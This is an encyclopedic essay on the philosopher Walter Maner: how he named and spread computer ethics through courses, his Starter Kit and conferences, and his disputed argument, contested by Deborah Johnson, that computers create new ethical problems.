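# Walter Maner and the founding of computer ethics

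## Maner's career and the naming of computer ethics

Walter Maner is an American philosopher and computer scientist. In 1976, while teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University, he began using the name "computer ethics" for a subject that he thought philosophers should study and universities should teach. The name had caught on by the early 1980s, and the field now has its own textbooks, journals, conferences and research centres. Maner taught one of the first courses in it, wrote a set of teaching materials called the Starter Kit in Computer Ethics, and argued in the 1990s that computers raise moral problems nobody had faced before.

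Maner conceived of computer ethics as a branch of applied ethics, the part of philosophy that applies moral theories and methods to practical fields such as medicine or business. A philosopher doing applied ethics starts with a decision that someone in the field has to make, such as whether a doctor may tell an employer about a patient's illness, and works out what general theories of right and wrong imply for it.

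### Before 1976

People had worried in print about computers and morals for almost thirty years by then. The first was Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). During the Second World War he helped to develop an antiaircraft gun that had to track a plane, calculate where it was going and fire accordingly. That work led to cybernetics, the science of information feedback systems. In *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (2000), the philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum, who later worked with Maner, regards Wiener as the real founder of computer ethics. In *Cybernetics* (1948), *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) and *God and Golem, Inc.* (1963), Wiener predicted a "second industrial revolution" and wrote about unemployment, computer security, the duties of computer professionals and the use of computers by people with disabilities. He had no name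 for this side of his work and apparently did not think of it as a new branch of ethics, and hardly anyone followed it up.

By the mid-1960s, criminals were using computers to rob banks, and the public had begun to fear what government agencies might do with computerised files. Donn Parker, who wrote books and articles on computer crime, published "Rules of Ethics in Information Processing" in 1968, later included in the anthology *Computer Ethics*. He also urged the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, to adopt a code of ethics. The ACM appointed him to head the committee that drafted the code, and adopted it in 1973.

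Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject through his program ELIZA, which crudely imitated a psychotherapist interviewing a new patient. He was appalled that some psychiatrists expected automated therapy to follow soon, and that students and staff at MIT confided in the program. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* came out in 1976, the year Maner came up with his name for the field. Bynum (2001), in *Computer ethics*, groups Parker, Weizenbaum and Maner as the pioneers of the 1970s.

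Parker wanted rules for a profession and Weizenbaum's book was one scientist's protest, whereas Maner wanted a university subject that involved philosophers. He arrived at the idea independently of Wiener, whose writing on these questions he did not know in 1976. He knew of it by the time he wrote his best-known paper, *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (Maner, 1996), where he cites an article Wiener published in 1960 and remarks that Wiener would be pleased to see "his work bearing late fruit". It is unclear whether Maner had read Parker or Weizenbaum by 1976.

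### The medical ethics course

The account of how the idea arose comes from Bynum, who gives it most fully in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*. While teaching his medical ethics course, Maner noticed that cases often became more complicated, or changed considerably, when a computer was involved. Occasionally the computer seemed to create a problem that would not otherwise have existed. He concluded that these problems needed their own branch of applied ethics, alongside medical ethics and business ethics.

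Bynum was not there and presumably has the story from Maner, since he first encountered computer ethics in 1978, when he attended one of Maner's workshops. Maner's own short account, in a footnote to the 1996 paper, gives the same year and the same three sorts of problem but leaves out the medical ethics course. There is no reason to doubt Bynum on this, but his account is a single line of testimony and includes none of the cases that the class discussed.

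The 1996 paper includes one hospital case. On 19 September 1989, the computer system of a hospital in Washington, D.C., broke down. It stored the date as the number of days since 1 January 1900, in a 16-bit word that could hold no number larger than 32,767. When the count reached 32,768 that day, the counter overflowed, the whole system collapsed, and the staff had to work by hand for a long time. The breakdown fits a pattern Maner had noticed thirteen years earlier. Hospitals have always had a duty to keep their patients safe, but it was new that this duty could depend on how many digits a programmer had allowed for a date. A medical ethics class could discuss at length who should be held responsible.

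Maner first considered the name "information ethics". He chose "computer ethics" instead, Bynum (2015) explains in *Notes to Computer and Information Ethics*, because the course he was planning was for computer science students and he meant to concentrate on problems that come from using computers. The name was sensible for a course, but it made the field narrower than it might have been, because Wiener's concerns had also included radio, television, newspapers and even libraries. Robert Hauptman took up "information ethics" in the late 1980s with a very broad meaning, and founded a journal under that name that mostly interested librarians and journalists.

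### Aggravated, transformed or created

Maner defined the new field as the study of ethical problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". The three verbs express claims of different strength.

Suppose a hospital keeps its psychiatric notes on paper in a locked cabinet. An unscrupulous clerk with a key can read a file or two before somebody comes in. If the hospital moves the notes to a computer, the same clerk can read ten thousand of them in an afternoon from another building. The computer has *aggravated* an existing problem, breach of confidence, by making it possible on a much larger scale.

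Suppose the hospital's computer compares pharmacy orders, appointment times and bills, and infers that a patient has an illness she has never mentioned to anyone. Under the old rule, staff kept secret what patients confided to them, so the rule doesn't obviously apply here. The hospital has to decide what confidentiality is supposed to protect before it can decide what to do. In this case the computer has *transformed* the problem. Maner's own example of such a change is property. People used to ask what they owned, and with software they have to ask what exactly they own when they own something.

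A *created* problem is one that would never have come up in a world without computers. The Washington breakdown may be an example, although Maner allowed that someone who thinks an old mechanical adding machine could fail in much the same way could say that computers only changed the form and scope of an existing problem. His colleague Deborah Johnson doubted that computers created any new moral problems.

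Of the three verbs, the first, "aggravated", is the easiest to defend but supports Maner's case the least. Plenty of inventions make old wrongs easier to commit (a getaway car helps a bank robber), and few people would set up a branch of philosophy for each of them. Maner came to agree, and wrote in the 1996 paper that he no longer thought, as he had in 1980 and 1985, that problems "merely aggravated by computer technology" deserved special status. He also complained that the field had wrongly taken in any misdeed that happened to involve a computer, and wanted to limit it to the few in which the computer was essential. He kept the retraction in a 1999 version of the paper, *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*. Bynum was still giving the definition with all three verbs in 2000, and most readers today meet it in the form that Maner had partly withdrawn.

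### The model of medical ethics

Medical ethics, an older and better developed field, gave Maner both the occasion for his idea and a model for the new field. According to *What is Computer Ethics?*, a page from Southern Connecticut State University, where Bynum worked, computer ethics would, like medical ethics, apply ethical theories and the decision procedures that philosophers in applied ethics already used. A textbook introduction, also called *What is Computer Ethics?*, says that Maner recommended two traditional theories, the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, which judges actions by how much good and harm they lead to, and the ethics of Immanuel Kant, which derives duties from reason. Maner therefore expected at first to handle the problems, even if they were new, with theories that were a century or two old.

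He also distinguished computer ethics from the sociology of computing, which studies how people and institutions actually behave when computers arrive, and from technology assessment, which estimates a technology's effects on society, usually for decision-makers. In the invented hospital, a sociologist might find out which staff look at records they don't need, and an assessor might estimate what would follow if every hospital in the country shared its files. A philosopher could use both results, but they wouldn't settle whether the hospital may draw conclusions about a patient's illness from her bills, which is the kind of question Maner wanted the new field to answer.

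Philosophers had begun to widen this boundary by 1985, though Southern Connecticut State University dates the change to nearly two decades after Maner began. That year James Moor offered a broad definition of computer ethics, which became the most influential. In 1989 Bynum proposed that the field cover the effects of information technology on human values generally, and he expressly included the sociology of computing, technology assessment and computer law. Maner's narrower definition makes it clear what a specialist should be good at, but a philosopher who keeps to it needs other people to find out what computers are actually doing to hospitals and patients.

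### Did Maner coin the term?

Maner wrote in a 1996 footnote, "I coined the term 'computer ethics' in 1976", and Southern Connecticut State University also credits him with coining it in the mid-1970s. Bynum was more careful in his short history, writing that Wiener had not used the term, "nor was it in common use before Maner". The textbook introduction uses similar wording.

These are different claims, and a single earlier use in print would refute only the first. None of the four accounts mentions an earlier use or describes a search for one. The phrase "computer ethics" does not appear in the titles of the best-known early articles. Parker's 1968 title refers to "ethics in information processing", and the titles of Weizenbaum's 1969 and 1972 articles include "computer" but not "ethics". Titles, though, are weak evidence of what the articles contain, and weaker evidence of what else people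 in computing were writing. Both words are ordinary, and a professional society was debating a code of ethics for its members in the years before 1973, so it would be a little surprising if nobody had already put them together.

The 1976 date is also less certain than it looks. It rests on Maner's memories twenty years later, including that in 1976 he could hardly convince anyone that "computer ethics" was more than an oxymoron. His earliest dated text with the phrase in its title is the Starter Kit, which he self-published in 1978. He also dated the discipline separately from the name. Elsewhere in the 1996 paper he called computer ethics "barely fifteen years old", counting from the definition in his 1980 monograph.

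*The History of Digital Ethics*, which Bynum did not write, is of limited help in settling who first used the name "computer ethics". It lists the name as the discipline's first, before "information ethics" and "digital ethics", but cites Bynum, Johnson and Vacura for it rather than Maner. There is good evidence that Maner spread the name through his courses and workshops, and he may well have thought of it independently, but whether he was the first to use it remains open.

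### From philosophy to computer science

Maner's career is much less well documented than his idea. Neither his 1996 paper nor Bynum's short history gives his degrees, dissertation subject, appointment dates or year of retirement. His career has to be pieced together from surviving addresses, notices and files.

Maner belonged to the philosophy department at Old Dominion. An undated article on data security, *As Computer Use Grows, So Do Moral Issues*, quotes him as a member of the university's Institute of Applied Ethics, so he had some standing as an authority on computers while he was there. By his own account, he was ready to create a curriculum by the autumn of 1977. He began teaching the new course shortly afterwards.

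By February 1991, the next firm date, he was in the computer science department of Bowling Green State University in Ohio. His address there appears in a conference announcement that Bynum sent to an email discussion group, Bynum (1991), in *4.1021 Conf*. He therefore moved at some point in the preceding thirteen years or so. This was an unusual move for a philosopher, and it is unclear whether he took a degree in computing first.

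He stayed at Bowling Green for the rest of the decade. In 1992 he sent a message about the Starter Kit from an address there, and Giordano and Clark (1992) forwarded it to the same discussion group in *6.0353 Computer Ethics*. The 1996 paper lists the same department. Blustein's archive, *Walt Maner's Files*, holds teaching files copied from Maner's Bowling Green homepage on 23 October 2000. PhilArchive's *Citations of* page lists his latest publication found so far, a chapter on heuristic methods for computer ethics in a 2002 book edited by Moor and Bynum.

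Maner's notes *Rapid Application Development* (1997) give an idea of his work as a computer scientist. They outline a way to build usable software in 60 to 90 days by dropping secondary features whenever the schedule slips. The notes are practical and fairly sceptical, and contain no philosophy. They include a label for the most reckless variant ("code like hell") and a list of conditions under which the method tends to fail. One of these is when lives depend on the product, which is about as close as the notes come to computer ethics.

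In the 1991 announcement, Bynum also listed Maner as "Director of the Artificial Intelligence Project" at Bowling Green. It is unknown what the project did, who else worked on it or how long it ran. The announcement describes Maner's publications only as articles on computer ethics, and the 1996 paper does not mention artificial intelligence. His title shows that he held a post in the area by early 1991, but it is not enough to support claims about his research or opinions on AI.

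## The course, the Starter Kit and the conferences

### The first course

Maner started teaching a computer ethics course soon after the autumn of 1977, about a year after he settled on the name. In a footnote to his 1996 paper, he describes it as one of the first university courses entirely about applied computer ethics. It began as an experiment, mainly for computer science students. According to Bynum's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the course was a success, and Maner taught it regularly at students' request. Bynum gives no enrolment figures and presumably got this from Maner too.

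A course like this was hard for others to copy, because a philosopher would have to read up on data files and computer crime, and a computer scientist would have to learn how to lead a discussion about right and wrong. In 1978 Maner put together teaching materials, the Starter Kit in Computer Ethics, to give to people at his workshops and talks.

### What the Starter Kit contained

The Starter Kit contained material for lecturers who wanted to start a course in computer ethics. It included a rationale for teaching the subject at a university, which they could use to persuade their departments, along with sample catalogue descriptions, a list of course objectives and some teaching tips. It also had discussions of privacy and confidentiality, computer crime, computer decisions, technological dependence and professional codes of ethics, which could be used as course content.

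Bynum had been working on the subject for a few years when he wrote about three of these topics in *A Discipline in its Infancy* (Bynum, 1982), an article for the Dallas Morning News. His examples show what a class could do with them. On privacy, he takes it as obvious that a secretary shouldn't be able to look up her boss's health problems on a terminal, then asks how much the boss may look up about the secretary. On crime, he points out that embezzlement and fraud are centuries old, but that a thief with the right passwords could now rob a bank from his own telephone. On computer decisions, he imagines an elderly couple who freeze to death at home because an electricity company's computer ordered their power cut off, and asks who is responsible.

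He also reports that Maner had the opposite of the usual worry about privacy. Maner thought secret codes were becoming so effective that people would have to ask who had the right to conceal the truth, and whether anyone could ever have the right to conceal it permanently. The article shows that Maner was still at Old Dominion in January 1982, so he presumably moved to Bowling Green between then and early 1991.

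The hospital breakdown in Washington would fit under technological dependence, and a teacher could use the ACM's code for the topic of professional codes.

According to Bynum, Maner published the Starter Kit himself in 1978, and Helvetia Press and a national resource centre for philosophy teaching reissued it in 1980. In his own footnotes, Maner mentions only the 1980 monograph and says that Bynum helped him publish it. Most likely, Maner made copies for his workshops in 1978, and he and Bynum turned these into a formal publication two years later. It is unclear how much Maner changed in between. Bynum also gives the title as both "Starter Kit on Teaching Computer Ethics" and "A Starter Kit for Teaching Computer Ethics".

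Helvetia Press sent the monograph to colleges and universities in America and elsewhere in the early 1980s. Bynum, who helped produce it, says it was distributed widely but gives no numbers.

### Workshops, a journal and a textbook

From 1978 Maner gave talks and ran workshops at conferences of philosophers and of computer scientists. Bynum went to one that year. In 1979 Bynum developed his own course and curriculum materials, and in the early 1980s he ran workshops around the country, introducing other teachers to the subject as Maner had introduced him.

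Bynum also edited *Metaphilosophy*, a journal he had founded in 1968, and in 1983 he used it to launch an essay competition on computer ethics. James Moor's "What Is Computer Ethics?" won and became the lead article of a special issue, *Computers and Ethics*, in October 1985. Bynum says that no issue of the journal had ever sold better.

One independent review is some evidence that people outside philosophy read the issue. Bruce Sesnovich, who wrote it, worked at the computer company Data General and was the kind of reader Maner had been trying to reach. His review appeared in the Boston newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, and he posted it online in May 1986 as *Computer Ethics*. He found the philosophy "tough going" and had to reread some passages, but he recommended the issue as an excellent first source for newcomers.

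The same issue contained "A Proposal for a Course on Computer Ethics", which Maner wrote with Philip Pecorino, a philosopher at Queensborough Community College in New York. The eleven-page paper appeared in the journal's series "The Philosopher as Teacher", and Sesnovich describes it as a plan for a college-level course. Maner later cited it, along with the 1980 monograph, as a statement of his earlier and broader view of the field, so it also made a case for the subject. It's hard to tell which man did more of the work, because Maner's footnote puts Pecorino's name first, while Pecorino's own list of writings, in Queensborough Community College's *Publications*, puts Maner's first.

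Deborah Johnson, Maner's colleague in the philosophy department at Old Dominion, also helped spread the subject. She became interested in his proposed field while he was developing the course. By the early 1980s she had moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State and won a grant to write teaching modules. She turned these into *Computer Ethics* (1985), the first major textbook in the field. Universities across the English-speaking world soon adopted it, and lecturers who had it had less need of the Starter Kit.

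Not every early course came from Maner. In his 1982 article, Bynum mentions one at Dartmouth College on the ethical and social impact of computing, another by John Snapper at the Illinois Institute of Technology on moral issues in computer science, and "a handful of others across the nation". He doesn't say that any of these teachers had met Maner or seen his materials. Privacy and computer crime were in the newspapers, so several people could easily have had the same idea independently.

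### The "underground movement"

Maner remembered these years as less successful than they might seem from Bynum's account. He wrote in 1996 that he and Bynum could not interest "the academic establishment" in computer ethics, "either philosophers or computer scientists", and that they survived as "an underground movement within the American Association of Philosophy Teachers".

The two accounts are compatible, because Bynum is counting the individual teachers who took up the subject and Maner is talking about the departments and professional bodies that ignored it. It also makes sense that a society for philosophy teachers welcomed them, since Maner was offering a course and advice on teaching it, while a philosophy department would have been more impressed by a theory.

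Some philosophers saw nothing of philosophical interest in computer ethics. *On the Nonexistence of Computer Ethics* (1990) compares computers with cars. It argues that any genuine philosophical issues that arise from using cars have very little to do with cars, and that moral philosophers should work on general theories of what is right, just or good. The objection is rather too broad, since it also applies to other branches of applied ethics, including medical ethics. Still, it shows that the resistance Maner perceived was real and had not disappeared by 1990.

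### The 1991 conference

In 1987 Southern Connecticut State University founded a Research Center on Computing and Society, with Bynum as its director. He and Maner then began planning a national conference. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, gave the university $13,755 for planning from June 1989 to August 1990. Computer ethics had been a marginal subject for more than a decade, but the conference's advisers included leading members of the main computing societies, specialists in the accreditation of computing degrees and five journal editors. A second NSF grant followed.

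Bynum and Maner co-chaired the National Conference on Computing and Values, held in New Haven, Connecticut, on 12–16 August 1991. Bynum (1991), in *Conference Announcement*, names six organisations that cooperated in the planning: the ACM, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, the American and Canadian philosophical associations, and the American Association of Philosophy Teachers. Richard Wright, executive director of the teachers' association, sat on the planning committee with Moor and Johnson. Maner handled registration from Bowling Green.

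The programme had six tracks:

- privacy
- crime and security
- who owns software and other intellectual property
- fair access to computers
- the teaching of computing and values
- policy on campus computing

Three of these go well beyond the Starter Kit's topics. Johnson had addressed software ownership, and access included computer use by people with disabilities, which Wiener had written about.

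Everyone who attended had to join a small group, which discussed one topic for two mornings, drew up suggestions for the next five years of research, and reported to the whole conference on the third morning. Between these sessions there were keynote addresses, panels and exhibits. The organisers wanted roughly equal numbers of computer professionals, philosophers, social scientists, policy makers, business leaders and administrators of academic computing, so that no single profession would dominate.

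The speakers' backgrounds were even more varied. *2nd Call, Computing & Values Conference, Aug 12-16* (Maner, 1991) lists among them the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, the artificial intelligence researcher Terry Winograd, the free software campaigner Richard Stallman and the California judge George Nicholson. It also lists John Perry Barlow and Mitch Kapor, two founders of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online.

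In February the organisers were planning for 500 people. By May Maner had lowered the limit to about 400, because of the working groups, and was telling readers there was still room. Bynum later reported that 400 people came, from 32 American states and seven other countries. This is an organiser's round number, but it is consistent with the limit Maner had announced.

### Proceedings and a second Starter Kit

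The conference produced several volumes of proceedings. Maner co-edited the one on teaching with Bynum and Fodor. *Teaching Computer Ethics* reprints Moor's 1985 essay as background reading, together with papers by Keith Miller and Donald Gotterbarn on how to fit ethics into a computer science degree. Bynum's main address follows, with four commentaries, a bibliography and Miller's report on the working groups' findings. Other volumes cover privacy and the use of computers on campus, the latter in Southern Connecticut State University's *Computer Ethics Issues In Academic Computing*. Bynum says that conference materials reached hundreds of colleges over the next two years.

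The teaching volume also became part of a new "Starter Kit", separate from Maner's original. Maner advertised it in June 1992, in a message that the posting *Computer Ethics* reproduces. For $525, a department got three 45-minute videos, the 110-page proceedings volume and a collection of course syllabuses. The Research Center had assembled the kit with a non-profit company that made educational programmes. In the first video, Maner and nine others discussed why and how to teach the subject.

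The advertisement gave a reason for buying it that Maner could not have used in 1978. The body that accredited American computer science degrees now required them to include "the social and ethical implications of computing", so even departments that didn't care for the subject had to teach some of it. This requirement probably filled more classrooms than the workshops had, but because of the workshops and the conference, materials were ready and there were people who knew how to use them.

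### ETHICOMP95

In 1995 Bynum and Simon Rogerson of De Montfort University in Leicester, England, organised ETHICOMP95, the first computer ethics conference in Europe. People from fourteen countries attended. Maner gave a keynote address arguing that some ethical problems are unique to computing. It became his best-known paper, published in April 1996 in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*. The issue also came out as a book, *Global Information Ethics*, edited by Bynum and Rogerson. ETHICOMP became a regular series, with later conferences in Madrid, Rotterdam and Rome.

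Maner seems to have held few formal positions in the field. Bynum's 1991 announcement identifies many of the speakers by their offices. Ronald Anderson, for example, chaired the ACM's special interest group on computing and society, and Johnson chaired a committee of the American Philosophical Association. Maner's entry lists only his project at Bowling Green and his articles. Neither Bynum's histories nor Maner's own footnotes mention any award to him or any office in the ACM.

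### Who founded computer ethics?

Bynum came to believe that Wiener founded computer ethics and that Maner named it and got other people to teach it. In his 1982 newspaper article, he had called it a new field and didn't mention Wiener. By 2000 he was putting "new" in quotation marks when he wrote about Maner's branch of ethics.

If the founder is whoever first did serious work on the questions, Bynum is right to name Wiener, who was almost thirty years ahead of Maner. The case for Wiener is much weaker if founding a field means getting other people to work in it. Maner started without having read Wiener on these questions, so Wiener's books had little influence on the courses that grew out of Maner's.

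Many scholars today start the history of computer ethics in 1985, usually with Moor's paper and sometimes with Johnson's textbook. Moor's paper has a claim because it offered an explanation of why computers raise so many ethical questions, and philosophers were still using its terms decades later. Johnson's textbook has one because, for about ten years, students and researchers in the field worked largely on the topics in its chapters. The Starter Kit was not influential for as long as either, and few people now cite it except as history.

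Starting the history in 1985 leaves out where that year's work came from. Moor's essay won a competition that Bynum set up after he learned of the subject from Maner, and Johnson took an interest in the field because Maner, her colleague, was inventing a course in it. Bynum adds that Maner and the people he inspired had created a "ready-made audience" for Moor's and Johnson's publications.

This gives Maner a substantial claim to have founded computer ethics, but somebody else would probably have organised the subject before long, perhaps under a different name. Moor published a paper in 1979 on whether there are decisions computers should never make, and Dartmouth and the Illinois Institute of Technology had courses by early 1982.

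## The argument that computers create new ethical problems

Deborah Johnson doubted from the start Maner's claim that computers create new ethical problems. While he was developing his course at Old Dominion, they discussed cases that allegedly involved a problem nobody had faced before computers. According to Bynum's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she agreed that computers gave old problems a "new twist", sometimes an important one, but did not accept that any problem was wholly new. Bynum doesn't say which cases they discussed. Other philosophers joined the dispute after Maner's ETHICOMP95 keynote, and it is now called the uniqueness debate.

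### Six reasons for a separate field

In the 1996 paper, Maner ranks six possible justifications for studying computer ethics from weakest to strongest. He rejects the two weakest, which are that the subject will make students behave like responsible professionals and that it will teach them to avoid abuses and catastrophes.

The third reason comes from Moor's 1985 essay. Moor calls computers "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do any task that can be described as inputs, outputs and the logical steps in between. People therefore keep finding that they can do new things that no adequate rule covers, a situation Moor called a policy vacuum. Filling one can take more than writing a rule, because it may be unclear what the rule is about. Anyone who wants to protect computer programs, for instance, first has to decide whether a program is more like a text, a process or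 an idea that nobody can own.

Maner thought policy vacuums were enough to justify an independent discipline, but he saw two drawbacks to this justification. The vacuums are temporary, so a specialist would always be trying to keep up with the latest product. Some disputes may also arise because two policies clash, and another policy wouldn't help resolve them.

His fourth reason, the weaker view, is that computers permanently transform some ethical issues so much that they need separate study. One of his examples is encryption, which had worried him since at least 1982 and now gave any criminal with a computer impenetrable privacy. His fifth, the stronger view, is that computers create entirely new ethical issues. He no longer counts problems that computers merely aggravate, which he had included in his original definition.

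The sixth and strongest reason would be that the new and transformed issues are numerous and coherent enough to define a field. Maner admitted that nobody had shown this "after fifteen years", a figure he changed to twenty in the 1999 version, *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*. In 1996 he partly blamed philosophers for contriving dilemmas that had no solution and made progress look impossible.

He also said that the weaker view was enough to justify the field, but he spent most of the paper on the stronger one, perhaps because Johnson already accepted something close to the weaker view.

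### Maner's test

Maner counts a problem as unique if computer technology plays an essential part in it, it involves exploiting some property that only computers have, and it would not have arisen without them. Moor's example of a burglar stealing a computer along with other office equipment fails the first condition.

Maner applies the third condition loosely, also counting problems that would have arisen without computers, but not in their "present, highly altered form". His word "unique" therefore covers both the weaker and the stronger view, and telling which one an example supports takes some care.

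To show that the computer is essential, Maner looks for a satisfactory analogy and argues that there isn't one. Such an analogy must involve a machine other than a computer, and people's moral intuitions about that machine must carry over readily to the computer case. He doesn't claim that his eight examples are typical of the field or central to it.

### The hospital's calendar

His first example is the 1989 hospital breakdown in Washington, where a count of the days since the start of 1900 outgrew its 16-bit word. A word of that size is a row of sixteen binary digits, which can form 65,536 different patterns. The count could go no higher than 32,767 because half of the patterns stood for negative numbers. A similar counter at the Bank of New York overflowed and left the bank with a $32 billion overdraft. (Maner says that the bank borrowed $24 million for a day to cover it, presumably a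 slip for $24 billion, since the interest came to about $5 million.)

Maner considers two analogies. A mechanical adding machine can also overflow, but he rejects it because he regards it as a primitive computer. The second is a car's odometer, which is not a computer and returns to zero after 99,999.9 miles. Dishonest dealers have used a small motor to push it past that limit and sell a worn-out car as a newer one. Maner rejects this analogy because nothing else in the car depends on the odometer, whereas a single bad number in the hospital brought down the whole system. He says the analogy would be satisfactory if the engine, brakes and wheels all stopped working when the odometer overflowed.

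The two machines really do differ in this way, but it is less clear that the difference matters morally. Other machines also fail like this (a snapped timing belt stops an engine). The moral question at the hospital was about carelessness, since patients depended on a system that somebody had built around a counter that would run out on a date anyone could have calculated. An engineer who fitted a boiler with a valve that was bound to fail in 1989 would be to blame for much the same reason.

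The limit was also partly a choice. A count of days doesn't need negative numbers, and if the programmers had used all 65,536 patterns for zero and positive numbers, the counter would have lasted until June 2079. They could also have stored the count in two words instead of one.

### Half a cent a month

Suppose a programmer at a bank writes code that moves half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts into his own. He makes $6,000 a year, and each customer loses six cents. Maner knew of very few reported cases of this trick, called salami slicing, but in one a bank employee in Ontario took $70,000 from customers. The trick interests him because a computer can move half a cent for far less than half a cent, so a thief can profit from amounts too small for any victim to care about.

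For comparison, Maner describes a heating-oil distributor who shorts every customer by one cup per delivery. By spring the distributor may have a few extra gallons. But he may not have enough customers to make this worthwhile, and he may need sensitive new meters, which he would have to clean and calibrate. If he takes more oil to cover these costs, his customers may notice.

This explains why the oil scheme pays badly, but not why anyone's moral intuitions should fail to carry over. They seem to carry over easily, since the distributor and the programmer are both thieves. By Maner's definition, this looks like a satisfactory analogy. Moor had already discussed a programmer who kept the fractions of a cent left over when a bank rounded its interest payments, and called it "an ordinary case of stealing". He thought the case belonged in computer ethics because a computer was essential to the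 theft and it was unclear what policy would best detect and prevent it.

Coin clipping is a much older parallel. Clippers shaved a little silver from the edge of each coin, then spent the coin at its full value. Although nobody lost much on any one coin, English law long treated clipping as treason. Maner's definition excludes this comparison because shears hardly count as a machine, but it's hard to see why a moral analogy should have to involve a machine.

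Maner has a better point when he describes salami slicing as "a kind of stealing that requires no taking", since the owners lose nothing they would miss. If theft is wrong because it harms the victim, it is hard to say why salami slicing is wrong. But the case of the oil distributor raises the same difficulty. The 1999 version omits both the distributor and the adding machine, though Maner shortened the whole paper and may have cut them only to save space.

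### Programs that nobody understands

Maner's argument from complexity is stronger. Programmers can build programs whose overall behaviour nobody can describe compactly, and they may understand the code without understanding how it works when it runs. He borrows Moor's example of the four colour conjecture, which says that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring areas must differ. Mathematicians at the University of Illinois proved it in 1976 by splitting the problem into thousands of cases, which computers worked through for more than a thousand hours. A person can examine any part of the calculation, but not all of it. More was at stake at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose main protection system had 300 to 400 microprocessors and more than 100,000 lines of code.

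Aircraft were complex before computers, but their engineers could rely on the physics of lift and thrust. Maner argues that no such laws govern the construction of software, so software engineers have a special duty to test their programs thoroughly and find better ways of proving them correct.

Testing every case is not feasible. Even a simple routine that reads a name and an address of twenty characters each, plus a ten-digit telephone number, has about 10^66 possible inputs. Maner says that if Noah had been running a trillion tests a second since he left the ark, he would be less than one per cent finished. In fact, Noah would have completed only roughly one part in 10^43 of the tests.

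Medicine is a comparison, though Maner's definition would exclude it too. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they deal with such gaps in knowledge by running trials. Maner could reply that trials are informative because patients resemble one another, whereas a program that has handled a million inputs correctly may fail completely on the next.

This reply draws on discreteness, another of Maner's examples. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had pointed out that small changes to most machines have small effects, but changing a single bit of a program can have drastic ones. For instance, controllers had to destroy a Venus probe worth $18.5 million because a hyphen was missing from a guidance program. Maner thinks this is particularly hard for utilitarians, who must predict an action's consequences before judging it, although they have always had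 to guess a good deal.

Programs have become harder to understand since 1996. Stahl (2021), in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI*, notes that it is hard to tell how current machine learning systems get from input to output, which contributes to worries about accountability and bias. People wrote the code that worried Maner, whereas a neural network gets most of its behaviour from training data.

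### The other four examples

Maner argues that because computers are so malleable, people have a duty to adapt them for users with disabilities, a duty they don't have with bicycles. His example is a quadriplegic sports fan who could operate a computer with a head-pointer.

Maner's example about speed is the Dow Jones index's fall of 86.61 points on 11 September 1986. Many analysts thought that traders' computers had accelerated it by spotting the same small price differences at once. Anyone could have done the arithmetic by hand, but the prices would have changed before they finished. Maner never quite says what the ethical problem is.

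Computers also store data in layers of code, which can make old records unreadable. In 1989, 200 reels of Public Health Service tapes had to be discarded because nobody could work out what the names and numbers on them meant. Maner concedes that the loss of culture is as old as civilisation, and in this case he mostly defends only the weaker view.

Perfect copying is a better example. Someone who copies a program leaves the owner with everything he had before, so Maner rejects a Brown University administrator's statement that software piracy is ethically the same as shoplifting. He also says photocopying is an unsatisfactory analogy, because the copies get worse with each generation. He seems right about shoplifting, but exact copying may be less new than he thought. *The History of Digital Ethics* points out that writing is already digital in the sense that a person can write exactly the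 same sentence twice. A pirated novel can be as good to read as an authorised one, and copyright is much older than computers.

### Johnson's reply

In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, Johnson (2001) describes computer-ethical problems as new species of traditional moral issues. They always involve something familiar, such as privacy, harm or responsibility, but the computer adds a feature that makes the usual rules difficult to apply. She argues that people couldn't recognise a problem as ethical unless it connected with moral ideas they already had. For example, we could call the strange behaviour of visitors from space immoral only if it had something in common with what we already judge by moral norms, such as killing or lying.

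Johnson doesn't think people can apply the old rules mechanically. Existing law could treat a program as an expression of an idea, a machine process or a series of mental steps, and none of these was already the correct answer. Policy makers partly decided what software was by deciding how to treat it. She also accepts that computers make new actions possible. Someone alone in a room can now press a few keys and release a virus that disrupts thousands of lives, which would not have made sense before computers.

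After these concessions, Johnson and Maner disagree little. Maner asks whether a problem would have arisen without computers, and Johnson asks whether people need a new ethical theory to deal with it. The virus is new by his standard and old by hers, so both can be right. Maner can also answer her argument about recognition. As her own account of software shows, knowing that a dispute is about property doesn't tell anyone how to settle it.

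### From missing analogies to new values

The main disagreement is over Maner's conclusion. He says people normally deal with an unfamiliar problem by finding a familiar one that resembles it and applying the same moral intuitions. If they can't find one, he argues, they have to discover new moral values, formulate new principles, develop new policies and find new ways to think.

A new policy is a much smaller change than a new value. The hospital needed a better rule for storing dates, but everyone already agreed that patients should be safe. Maner names no new moral values in the paper. He does name new duties, such as testing software, but these look like old duties to take care and to help people, applied to computers.

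People without an analogy can also reason from general principles. A utilitarian can try to weigh the benefits and harms of copying software without comparing it to anything. Besides, Maner considers only one or two analogies for most of his examples, so he may have missed good ones.

Himma (2007), in *Foundational issues in information ethics*, separates several claims that philosophers might be making when they call computer ethics unique. One is that existing ethical theories can't resolve some ethical problems involving computers, even for a perfectly intelligent observer. A more modest claim is that people lack the analogies that would show them how the theories apply. Himma attributes the modest claim to Maner, a charitable reading that is probably the best version of his argument. It allows that the old theories may contain the answers. But Maner needs the stronger claim to show that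 people need new values and principles, and his examples don't establish it.

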